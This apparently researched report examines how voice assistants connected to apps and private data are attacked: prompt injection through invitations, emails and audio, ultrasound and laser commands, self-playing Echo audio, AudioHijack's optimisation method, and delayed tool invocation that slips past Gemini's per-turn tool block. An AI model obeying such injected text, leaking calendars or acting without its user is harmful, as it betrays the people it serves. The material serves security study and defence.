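# Voice assistants with access to apps and private data: prompt injection, malicious apps and permission design

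## How a voice assistant reaches apps and private data

A voice assistant is software that answers or acts on a spoken or typed request. For most of the 2010s, Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant set timers, played music and read out the weather. Their 2026 successors run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the companies have connected them to people's messages, email, calendars, photos, shopping accounts and household devices. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life* describes a demonstration at Apple's developer conference in June 2026, where a presenter asked Siri to plan a watch party for a World Cup match. Without the presenter touching an app, Siri fetched the schedule from the web, suggested dishes from the two countries, searched the message history for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation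 and prepared it for a group chat.

To work with apps and private data, a voice assistant has to read text written by other people and be able to act with its owner's permissions. Anyone who can get text or sound to the assistant, or get an app onto the same phone, may be able to use those permissions.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone says to a phone, "Tell Dana I'm running late."

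A small program on the device listens all the time for a wake word, a set phrase such as "Hey Siri", "Hey Google" or "Alexa", and discards everything else. iPhone users can also start Siri with the side button or a swipe down from the top of the screen (Apple, 2026). The assistant receives only sound at this step, and that sound could come from any source in range of the microphone, including a guest, a child or a television.

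Next the assistant has to turn sound into something a model can use. In the older design, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and passes on only that. A large audio-language model takes in the sound directly, so background voices and noise reach the model as well. Recognising a name like "Dana" takes extra data. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* lists what a device may send for this purpose: contact names and relationships ("my dad"), the names of installed apps, reminder lists, smart-home accessories and family members' devices. The user typed most of these labels, but developers chose the app names, and relatives may have named their own devices.

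The language model then receives the request along with standing instructions from the company, descriptions of the tools it may use, the conversation so far, and any personal data that seems relevant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google arranged this in Gemini. One model, the orchestrator, plans a series of tasks and passes each to a specialised agent. The Google Calendar agent, for instance, has its own tools for finding a free slot or creating an event. Gemini also has a short-term memory, which is the current conversation, and a long-term memory, which holds facts the user has asked it to save and information from the user's files, emails and meetings.

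The model needs almost none of this to send the message to Dana. But a slightly different request, "tell Dana when my last meeting ends", requires it to read the calendar. Anyone who can send the user an invitation could have written the text it reads there.

The model now produces a tool call, a structured request to run a particular function. In this case the function sends a message, and the call has Dana's number in one field and "I'm running late" in another. Ordinary code carries out the call. No new data comes in at this step, but the model filled both fields based on everything it has read, so everyone who wrote part of that material has had a chance to influence what the fields contain.

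On an Android phone, a messaging app carries out the function. Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains that the Google app needs permission to use SMS, that access to the phone's contacts helps, and that Gemini by default picks the app it last used for the same person. When asked to send a message, the app returns only a status, such as confirmation that the message was sent or a notice that two contacts share a name. After a search, the app returns the content itself, perhaps the full text of an email, which becomes part of the model's input for the next step.

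Finally, the assistant speaks its reply, which everyone in the room can hear. If the user then asks what Dana answered, Dana's words also become part of the model's input. Gemini's Messages connection can't read a user's texts, but a separate connection can read and answer message notifications, including those from social media apps, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*. A stranger can therefore get text into the model's input by sending a direct message that produces a notification.

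### Three ways into an app

The oldest route is the voice skill, which developers built for Alexa and Google Assistant before assistants relied on language models. The developer of a pizza skill, for example, registers a name for it and phrases that customers might say. When a customer says one of them, the assistant matches it to a type of request, picks out details such as size and topping, and sends the result to the developer's server. The server returns words for the assistant to speak, so the developer controls what the user hears from a loudspeaker they trust. The skill never runs on the user's device and mostly receives only what the user says while it is open.

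With declared actions, by contrast, the developer of an ordinary phone app lists what the app can do, and the operating system offers that list to the assistant. On Apple systems these actions are called App Intents. If a developer builds a "delete photo" action to fit one of Apple's standard templates, or schemas, Siri's model can choose to call it as a tool. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 training session for developers, stresses that the model both makes this choice and supplies the arguments.

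Android's equivalent is AppFunctions. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the developer marks the functions to share, a Google library writes them into a file, and Android indexes the file. An assistant with a special permission can then look up the functions, pick one and run it. In one of Google's examples, a user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and calls the shopping app's function to add them. The text of Lisa's email passes through the model, and the two apps never communicate directly. As of May 2026, only trusted testers could use AppFunctions with Gemini. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, developers can also bypass the phone by letting the assistant connect to their company's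 server through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving tools to language models.

The third route needs no cooperation from the developer at all, because the assistant operates the app's screen as a person would. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the procedure:

1. An assistant that came preinstalled on the phone asks for a session with up to six apps.
2. Android shows the user a permission dialog.
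3. If the user agrees, the apps open on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out what to do, simulates a tap, a swipe or some typing, and repeats.
4. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a payment.

In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) tried task automation with the Indian food delivery app Zomato. Gemini navigated out of an irrelevant settings screen, searched for the restaurant, chose the dish and portion size, added a free dessert, and stopped at payment.

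A declared action is a single function with a few named inputs, so its developer can work out the worst misuse in advance. An assistant that operates the screen can do anything the user could do by touch in that app, and everything on the screen becomes input, including menus, product listings, reviews and chat messages that strangers wrote. Google warns in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that malicious instructions inside an app could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through the app's chat.

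### The sandbox and the confused deputy

Phone operating systems are designed to protect apps from each other. The sandbox gives each app its own storage, which other apps can't read. An app needs the user's permission to use shared resources such as the contact list or the microphone. A torch app without permission to read contacts can't read them, even if its code tries to.

A voice assistant is useful because it carries information between apps that are otherwise isolated from each other. It holds many permissions at once and takes requests in plain language, so an obvious strategy for an attacker without any permissions is to get the assistant to act on their behalf.

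Computer scientists have known about the general problem for decades. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler (the "deputy") had two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and no way to distinguish which one it was using when it opened the file.

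*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) compares the language model's role in an assistant to the compiler's, looking at apps that plug into ChatGPT. The model can call the tools of every app in the conversation. A malicious app cannot do this, but it can add text that induces the model to call another app's tools with values the attacker chose. The same thing can happen across the sandbox on phones. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) describes an agent that reads private data in one app, retains it while switching apps, and types it into a malicious app that never had permission to see it. The agent was allowed to read the first screen and type on the second, so the sandbox did not technically fail.

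Apple processes harder Siri requests on servers that, by its account, neither store the data nor let Apple see it. This addresses concerns about Apple's own access, but as Scientific American points out, neither this design nor encryption prevents an assistant from misusing access it legitimately has.

Hardy's compiler could be fixed with "capabilities", the remedy his paper suggests. Each request would carry its own proof of authority, so the customer's file name would come with only the customer's rights. A language model is harder to fix this way because it receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that language models inherently don't distinguish instructions from data, and that designers should think of them as an "inherently confusable deputy". The NCSC regards training and labelling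 methods as attempts to add that distinction to a system that lacks it.

### Prompt injection

A model's prompt is everything it receives before it responds. Prompt injection means adding instructions to the prompt that work against the people who built or use the system.

In a direct injection, as Nassi and colleagues put it, the user is the attacker. The user types or speaks a request meant to make the assistant break its operator's rules, for example to get an undeserved discount from a shop's chatbot. In an indirect injection, which matters far more for voice assistants, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, meaning anything the assistant reads or hears that someone else could have produced. The attacker then waits for the user to ask an innocent question that makes the assistant take in that content.

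(Speech muddles the distinction a bit. A thief who picks up a locked phone and asks Siri to read out the latest messages is using the assistant, but isn't its owner. That isn't really an injection at all. The request is plain and the assistant understands it correctly. What has gone wrong is the check on who is asking.)

Apple distinguishes two ways an indirect injection can change what an assistant does. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters of an action. For example, the user wants to message their mother, and the injected text makes the assistant send the message to the attacker instead. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action runs. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant instead opens a web page whose address contains the email's text, which sends that text to whoever runs the page.

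The difference affects what a defence has to check. In Dana's case, a rule that limits the assistant to sending messages after a request to send one would stop it from deleting photos. The rule would not catch a wrong number in the recipient field, because the action is correct and only its contents are wrong.

The programmer Simon Willison names three conditions that together put an assistant in danger, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": the system can read private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then write text that instructs the assistant to fetch the data and send it out. The channel it leaves through may not be obvious. Scientific American describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers at Aim Security planted instructions in a single email. When the recipient later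 asked Copilot about something unrelated, the private data left through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

Apple widens the third condition from outside communication to any side effect, meaning any change that an action makes beyond the conversation. This seems right for a phone, because deleting a photo or spending money can harm the user without leaking any data. An action that looks harmless can also set up a later attack. In Apple's example, an injection can write further instructions into the text label of a kitchen timer, and the model will read them the next time the user asks which timers are running.

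Willison's conditions are a useful test because a designer can, in principle, remove one of them. On a phone assistant, that is hard to do without losing the functions people want. The assistant needs private data to give personal answers, every email and invitation brings in untrusted content, and much of what people ask for involves sending something.

### What the main assistants can reach in late 2026

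**Siri AI**, Apple's language-model version of Siri, came with iOS 27 in September 2026. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it launched as a beta, with a waitlist, on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models. It can search messages, emails, photos and notes, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and look things up on the web. It can also search data in other companies' apps if their developers have added it to Spotlight, the device's search index. Apple says it can take actions in apps including Messages, Music and Reminders, and App Intents let it do so in third-party apps. Users can exclude individual apps in the settings. Siri AI is not yet available on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, where Apple objects to what regulators would require it to open to rival assistants.

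**Gemini** on Android has the most varied routes to apps and data. Connected Apps lets it work with Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Google Home, send texts, make calls and use WhatsApp. Gemini keeps its access to calls, messages, WhatsApp and the phone's own controls even if the user turns off the Keep Activity setting. It can also operate some apps through their screens, a feature Google launched in March 2026 with six apps for rides, food and coffee. By 12 November, Siddiqui had found 114 apps, including Outlook, Teams and Slack, on the list that Google's servers send to Android 17 phones, although being listed doesn't mean the automation works yet. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a counterfeit copy doesn't qualify. That same week, Google announced that it would expand the feature to the UK, India and Japan.

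**Alexa+**, the language-model version of Alexa, is centred on the home and the shopping account. According to Amazon's announcement (2025, updated July 2026), it can work with tens of thousands of services and devices. It controls lights and other appliances, orders groceries and takeaway food, and uses the customer's purchase history, delivery addresses and payment preferences. According to Amazon's list of Alexa+ features, it also manages connected calendars, sends emails, finds photos and shows footage from Ring security cameras. Many of the documents it receives are forwarded by the customer. Amazon suggests forwarding emails from the children's school so that Alexa+ can add the dates to the calendar, which means the customer is passing it text that someone else wrote. Amazon also describes Alexa+ navigating websites to book an oven repair without the customer having to supervise.

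### What voice changes

Much of the above would apply to a chatbot with the same connections. Speech makes some of it worse, mainly because people talk to assistants when they can't look at a screen or use their hands.

Siri AI works through AirPods, in cars and on watches, and Gemini will start a screen-operation task after "Hey Google". Google says in its guidance that the most important protection during such a task is for the user to monitor it. A driver can't do that, and a cook with wet hands can't easily open the progress view and press stop. Gemini also keeps working in the background after the user closes the chat. Any question the assistant asks before acting has to be short enough to say aloud, so it tends to leave out details that would reveal an attack if shown on a screen, such as an unfamiliar number or a strange web address.

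The user may also never see or hear the malicious text. Gemini summarises long messages by default when it reads notifications aloud, and a two-sentence summary may leave out a paragraph of odd instructions addressed to an AI that the user might have noticed in the original. By the time the user hears the summary, the model has already processed those instructions.

Unlike a keyboard, which takes input only from whoever is touching it, a microphone takes input from the whole room, including anything playing in it. The wake word limits this to the period after someone says it, but that period is getting longer. With Alexa+, a customer says "Alexa" once and then carries on a back-and-forth conversation. Unless the device can tell voices apart, a remark from another person or the television can become part of the exchange.

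Bystanders can speak to a voice assistant and also overhear its replies, which can expose private information in a shared space such as a kitchen or an office. Some phones give these replies while locked. Apple allows Siri requests on the lock screen because they suit quick tasks and times when the user's hands are busy, but its engineers warn developers that someone holding another person's locked phone could use the same feature to extract data or run actions. On Android, Gemini can read out and answer notifications on a locked phone if the owner has turned on the relevant lock-screen and notification settings.

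## Commands hidden in sound

The simplest way to attack a voice assistant is to speak a command to it. A visitor can do that, but the owner will probably hear the command and cancel it. From the mid-2010s on, researchers looked for commands that a device would obey and a person nearby wouldn't notice. Their early attacks targeted older assistants, which work from a transcript. Large audio-language models have since made it possible to attack without addressing the device, by tampering with a recording that the user later asks about.

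### Noise that a phone transcribes as speech

A speech recogniser typically cuts audio into slices of about 20 milliseconds, reduces each slice to a few numbers that describe its dominant frequencies, and works out the words from those numbers. This discards a lot of detail that human listeners rely on. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues exploited this difference in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), building on a 2015 attack by Tavish Vaidya and others. They reduced a synthetic voice speaking a command to numbers of this kind, then rebuilt a sound from the numbers with noise added. They adjusted the process by trial and error until people struggled to transcribe the result but Google's recogniser still transcribed it correctly.

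The researchers played the disguised commands through ordinary loudspeakers in a conference room, about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 that were using Google's speech recognition. With various background noises, the phones correctly interpreted 60% of the disguised commands, compared with 85% of the normal ones. The attack stopped working beyond 3.5 metres. The researchers then paid people online to transcribe the clips. Only 22% of listeners understood the disguised "OK Google", which the phones recognised 95% of the time. However, 94% understood the disguised "Call 911", which the phones recognised only 40% of the time. Listeners could replay each clip and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who overhears a clip once at home would probably do worse.

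An attacker who knows the recogniser's internals can hide commands better. In a second version of the attack, Carlini and colleagues used that knowledge to make commands that people in their listening tests couldn't understand. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) set out to make hidden commands that don't depend on knowledge of a specific model or on particular microphones and speakers.

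Attackers could put such sounds in a popular online video or play them over the speakers in an office or a lift. But people can still hear the sounds, even if they can't make out the words, and a strange noise followed by a phone waking up is suspicious.

### Ultrasound and laser light

Human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) moved spoken commands above that limit, so nobody in the room could hear them. They generated an ultrasonic tone and varied its strength to follow the waveform of a recorded voice, which is how AM radio carries speech.

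The microphone converts the signal back into speech because of a small imperfection. In an ideal microphone the output is proportional to the input. In a real one there is also some distortion, which Zhang and colleagues model as a squared term:

output = A × input + B × input²

If the voice is m(t) and the ultrasonic tone has frequency f, the attacker transmits (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft). Squaring this produces some components at twice the ultrasonic frequency, plus a slowly varying part equal to ½(1 + m(t))² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)², which contains the original voice and a little distortion. Phones have a filter that removes frequencies above the audible range, but it comes after the microphone. By then a copy of the voice is already within that range, so the filter lets it through.

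The researchers tested 16 types of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and the navigation system of an Audi Q3. They ran most of the tests with a laboratory signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. The commands worked on every device except the iPhone 6 Plus, where the researchers could wake Siri from 2 centimetres away but couldn't get it to accept a command. On the other devices, the maximum range varied from a few centimetres to 175 centimetres, and it was 165 centimetres on an Amazon Echo. A portable version of the equipment, made from a smartphone and less than $3 worth of extra parts, reached 27 centimetres. Background noise made the commands much less reliable. An Apple Watch obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time in an office, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% of the time with street noise.

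Another ultrasound attack from the same year, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), succeeded every time on an Android phone 3 metres away and 80% of the time on an Echo 2 metres away. Extending the range much further is difficult because a loudspeaker distorts sound in the same way as a microphone, so turning up the power makes the loudspeaker itself produce audible speech. One group extended the range to about 7.6 metres by splitting the signal among 61 speakers.

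That figure comes from *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020), which describes an attack that works from much farther away by using light. The researchers found that the tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a laser beam as if it were sound. If the beam's brightness follows the waveform of a recorded command and the beam hits the microphone's opening, the device registers the command. To find out why, they opened a microphone and aimed the laser at each of its parts. Light striking the chip produced a signal, which disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque resin. With the chip covered, light striking the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound, still produced a signal. They concluded that the light creates an electric current in the chip and probably also makes the diaphragm vibrate.

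The researchers tested 17 devices and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. At close range, the laser power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9. The US limit for a consumer laser pointer is 5 milliwatts. With that power and a telephoto lens, they could control a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres away, the full length of their corridor. Even at 60 milliwatts, the range for phones was only 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for the two Android phones. In the most realistic test, the researchers stood in a bell tower and used a 5-milliwatt beam to send commands through a closed double-glazed window to a Google Home on a window sill 75 metres away.

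The researchers also found that such an attacker could often get an assistant to open a garage door without giving a code. An August smart lock required a PIN but didn't limit wrong guesses, so a program that spoke every four-digit code in turn needed at most 36 hours to open it. Alexa's own PIN check allowed only three attempts before the user had to use the phone app.

A laser attack requires a clear line of sight, and the owner may notice the device light up or respond. The attacker can first tell the device to lower its volume, so that the owner is less likely to hear the response. Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple and other manufacturers before publishing the findings in November 2019.

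Both the ultrasound and the laser attack exploit the physics of the microphone. A software update can't change that, but it can change how the device handles the signal. For example, the laser hit only one of the several microphones on each device, so a device could reject commands that its other microphones didn't pick up. None of the devices did this. Hardware can also be designed to resist such attacks, as the iPhone 6 Plus shows for ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the traces that ultrasound leaves in the recorded speech. It classified all 14 test clips correctly, but the test was very small and every clip was a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri".

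### An Echo that obeys its own loudspeaker

Smart speakers have both a microphone and a loudspeaker, so an attacker may not need separate sound equipment. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Amazon Echo would carry out commands in audio it was playing itself.

An attacker could get the audio onto the Echo in two ways. A visitor could pair a phone with it over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds and required no PIN, and then reconnect days later from outside the house. A malicious skill could also tune the Echo to an internet radio station controlled by the attacker, who could then send commands to many Echos at once. The second method worked only in the United States, where Amazon allowed that type of skill, and the attacker first had to trick the user into opening the skill.

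An Echo turns down its audio when it detects the wake word, so it often missed the end of longer commands in that audio. A second flaw, which affected only the Bluetooth method, let the attacker keep the volume up, roughly doubling the recognition rate. Using this flaw, the researchers switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts on a third-generation Echo Dot, called a number of their choice in 11 of 15, and changed calendar entries in 8 of 9. All five attempts to buy something on Amazon resulted in a purchase, but one was for the wrong product.

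Alexa asked for confirmation before making calls and purchases, and sometimes before other actions. The researchers faked the user's consent by adding a spoken "yes" to the recording a few seconds after the command. This worked because Alexa accepts both the command and the confirmation by voice, so an attacker who can speak to the device can also answer its questions.

A third flaw let a skill eavesdrop. Alexa normally closes a skill if the user doesn't reply within eight seconds, but a skill that padded its responses with silence could stay open for more than an hour. The researchers built one that impersonated Alexa. It recorded each request, passed it to the real Alexa service, and read out the answer. In a trial with three households, it captured all 41 commands. The participants noticed that the replies were slow but blamed a bug. One restarted the device after seeing its light blink.

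The attack's main weakness was that people could hear it. Everyone in the same room heard the synthetic voice, although nobody in a non-adjacent room did, so an attacker would have to wait until the owner was asleep or out. Esposito and colleagues also used an existing research tool to hide commands in songs, but the Echo executed at most 2% of those commands, even when it stood in a favourable position with objects close by.

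The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. The public vulnerability record, listed by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE as *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), gives a score of 9.8 out of 10, or critical. In March 2022 Amazon told Threatpost that it had fixed the problem with skills that used long silences, and that it monitors published skills for similar behaviour. HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* reported that an attacker close enough to pair over Bluetooth could still carry out the attack after the patch.

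### Instructions inside a recording

All of these attacks work only if the device treats the attacker's sound as a command from its user. The attacker therefore has to wake the device and reach its microphone when nobody will interfere.

Large audio-language models remove these requirements. A user can give such a model a recording and ask for a summary, a translation or the name of a song. The recording is untrusted content, like an email from a stranger, and the model can confuse it with the user's request, especially when both are audio. The attacker only has to alter the recording and wait for a user to ask about it.

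Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, have studied this attack in the most detail. They call their method AudioHijack. Their attacker can change the audio data but can't see or influence what the user says or types. They suggest several ways for the altered audio to reach a model:

- A user uploads a song, a video or a recorded conversation from the internet.
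- The attacker takes part in an online meeting that an AI assistant is listening to.
- An agent fetches audio by itself from a web page or a chat message.

In AudioHijack, the attacker first chooses what the model should say, such as the opening of a tool call that sends an email, and then searches for small changes to the recording that make this reply likely. Once the model has produced those words, it tends to continue as if the user had asked for the action. The attacker could instead mix a quiet spoken instruction into the recording, but the user might hear it, and some of these models don't follow spoken instructions.

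Written as an optimisation problem, with x for the original recording, x′ for the altered one, c for the user's request, r for the reply the attacker wants and M for the model, the goal is:

minimise L(M(x′, c), r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

L measures how far the model is from giving the reply r, and ε limits how much the recording may change. The attacker repeatedly calculates how a slight change to the recording would affect L, then adjusts the recording to lower L. This calculation requires the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

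Some models make the calculation difficult because they first convert sound into a series of codes from a fixed list. A slight change in the sound usually leaves the codes the same, so the attacker can't tell whether it helped. Chen and colleagues calculated the adjustments using a weighted blend of codes instead of a single code, so that small changes have a measurable effect.

A bigger problem is that the attacker doesn't know the user's request, c. When the researchers tuned a recording to a single request, it succeeded only 18% to 65% of the time with other requests, depending on the intended misbehaviour. They therefore optimised each recording for 100 different requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They also examined attention, the weight the model gives to each part of its input while producing a reply. In failed attacks, the model tended to give more attention to the user's request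 than to the recording, so the researchers added a term to the optimisation goal that favours recordings that receive more attention. In the comparison with single-request recordings, those optimised across many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time.

The alterations also have to escape the user's notice. Adding them directly to the recording creates electronic noise, so AudioHijack passes short stretches of the recording through filters that imitate the echo of a real room. The result resembles the same recording made in a more echoing space. Music hides the changes particularly well because it often has reverberation already.

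The title calls the result "imperceptible", which is stronger than the evidence. On PESQ, a standard computed measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, the altered speech scored 3.16, against 2.23 for the best method that simply added noise. But the researchers compared their version with an original that already had echo added, so the score doesn't reflect how noticeable the echo is. They also ran no tests with human listeners. Such tests mattered in the 2016 experiments, where nearly everyone understood one of the three disguised commands.

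### How well AudioHijack worked

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 openly available models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Google's Gemma-3n. They tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing the user's request, stating falsehoods, passing on a phishing link, adopting a strange persona and misusing tools. Average success on requests that the attack hadn't been optimised for ranged from 79% to 96%. The exception was SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its short list of 1,000 sound codes, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to alter the input.

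Only three of the models could use tools. The researchers let them search the web, download a file, list calendar events and send an email. The most worrying attack for a personal assistant made the model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini did better because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, but it didn't always ask, so a designer couldn't depend on it to do so.

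The altered part can be a small fraction of a long recording. In a test on Gemma-3n, changing 15 seconds of each clip succeeded 97% of the time with one-minute clips and 58% with ten-minute clips. Changing 30 seconds of the ten-minute clips raised their success rate to 89%. Preparing a recording took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics processors. The test covered only the smallest model and one of the mildest misbehaviours, in which the model claims it can't hear anything.

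The researchers then tried the attack on commercial services. The paper's list of contributions mentions two voice agents, but its results cover three: Phi-4-Multimodal, which Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud service, and Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small from the French company Mistral AI.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
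| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two agents, the researchers prepared the recordings on a downloadable version of the same model. For Voxtral Small, they reused recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which processes sound in the same way but has a different language model. These recordings succeeded less often but still worked in some cases, so an attacker can sometimes prepare recordings on a model closely related to the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between models from different families.

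For each misbehaviour, the researchers selected 50 attacks that had already succeeded on their own copy of a model. The percentages in the table are the share of these attacks that also worked on the commercial version. An attacker who didn't first test on a copy would have a lower success rate. The researchers defined the tools themselves, and they didn't test Siri, Alexa or the Gemini assistant, whose weights aren't public, or any phone or smart speaker.

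They also sent every recording to the commercial agents as data, through the companies' programming interfaces. If an attacker played the same recording from a television near a phone, the loudspeaker's distortion, the room's echo and any background noise would alter it before it reached the model, and could easily destroy such finely tuned changes. The songs that failed on the Echo suggest that this loss can be severe, although they used an older technique against a different kind of system. AudioHijack is therefore good evidence of a danger from files that users upload or that agents fetch. It is not known whether the attack would work through the air, or in the meeting scenario, where the sound might pass through a microphone and a video call's compression. Chen and colleagues reported their findings to both companies.

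### Detecting and filtering malicious audio

Most defences proposed for the older attacks try to establish whether a command comes from a person speaking to the device. Carlini and colleagues reported a classifier that detected their disguised commands with 99.8% accuracy. They also examined having the device announce when it has accepted a command, and having it ask the user for a spoken response to a challenge. Esposito and colleagues suggested that an Echo should ignore any wake word in the audio it is playing. They also discussed liveness detection, which looks for signs that a sound comes from a loudspeaker, such as low frequencies that a human voice can't produce, or uses an extra sensor to detect a person's breath.

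Liveness detection can't stop an attack like AudioHijack, because the person making the request is the real user and the recording isn't supposed to be live speech. A defence has to find something wrong with the recording or with the model's response to it.

Chen and colleagues tested five such defences. The least demanding was to warn the model about malicious audio in its standing instructions, with an example of a normal exchange and one of an attack. On Voxtral-Mini, this reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most types of misbehaviour. They also had the model check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. The check worked best against openly malicious replies. It missed almost all the cases where the model refused to help or claimed it couldn't hear, since those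 replies can pass for ordinary answers.

Two other defences assume that such finely tuned changes are fragile. WaveGuard, originally designed for speech recognisers, distorts the audio slightly, for example by filtering or resampling it, and compares the results before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. The researchers adapted it to compare the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. They measured performance by AUC, a score where 1 means perfect separation of malicious from harmless recordings and 0.5 is no better than guessing. WaveGuard scored below 0.6 with every type of distortion, probably because the echo-like changes survive this kind of processing. Hiding part of the audio from the model worked better, scoring 0.71 to 0.85. But when the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, this method still missed between 21% and 36% of attacks and wrongly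 flagged the same share of harmless recordings.

The most successful detector analysed the model's attention. AudioHijack works by drawing attention away from the user's request and towards the recording, which leaves a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier trained on this pattern caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were malicious. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so app developers who only use the model through a programming interface cannot apply it.

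The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew about the detector. They weakened the part of the optimisation that attracts attention, which lowered the attack's success rate by no more than ten percentage points. The detector now caught only 69% of the malicious recordings.

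## Instructions hidden in invitations, emails and shared documents

Attackers can deliver instructions more easily through text than through sound. An invitation, an email or a shared document reaches the user's account exactly as the attacker wrote it, and can stay there for days until the user asks the assistant about the week's meetings or the latest mail. In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues examined how much harm such text could do through the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They assumed an attacker who has a laptop, knows the victim's email address and isn't an expert in attacking machine-learning systems.

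### From an invitation to an open window

In one demonstration, the researchers used a calendar invitation to open the windows of a flat. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. If the recipient's calendar accepts invitations from everyone, the event appears there without the recipient doing anything.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator, the model that plans the work, calls the Google Calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns their titles.
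3. The attacker's title is now part of the conversation. It begins with text that imitates the end of the calendar data, so the rest resembles a new instruction: do nothing yet, but open the window when the user says "thanks" or something similar.
4. Gemini lists the events and the user thanks it. The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, and the window opens.

Google had designed Gemini to prevent one agent from triggering another. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent returns its output without sharing its working context. But the calendar agent has to include event titles in its output, so the attacker's text reached the orchestrator as part of that agent's normal output.

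Users can restrict their calendars to invitations from known senders, or to those they have answered. Nassi and colleagues doubt that many do. Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could put users off. The setting also wouldn't stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who are plausible attackers if the aim is to find out where someone is.

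### Waiting for the user's next reply

The attack had to wait for the user's "thanks" because Google's protections prevented an injection from activating an unrelated agent immediately, according to SafeBreach (2026), the security company that took part in the study. The researchers got around this with delayed tool invocation, a technique the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. The injected text plants a conditional instruction in the conversation, and an ordinary message from the user later triggers it. The tool call then appears to follow from something the user said.

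Rehberger found the technique in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Gemini was then called, and described it in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He had noticed that an injection could make the assistant search for flights and hotels but not open the user's emails or documents. Google had blocked the tools for opening them in any turn (one request and its reply) that brought in untrusted content, but the block ended with the turn. Rehberger wrote an email instructing Gemini to fetch a document about cats from the user's Google Drive at the next request. After he had Gemini read the email and then sent another message, Gemini printed the document in the chat.

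That did little harm by itself, because Google had already closed the known way of getting text out of the chat. Rehberger warned that the technique would be much more serious if someone found another way out, or if Google added tools that could write or post. By the time of the invitation study, Gemini could delete events and operate household devices.

### Five kinds of attack

Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 cases into five classes. All of them begin with short-term context poisoning, in which the injected text stays in the current conversation and affects later replies. Sometimes the attacker needs nothing more. In one test, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. In another, Gemini responded to the user's thanks by recommending and linking to a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter.

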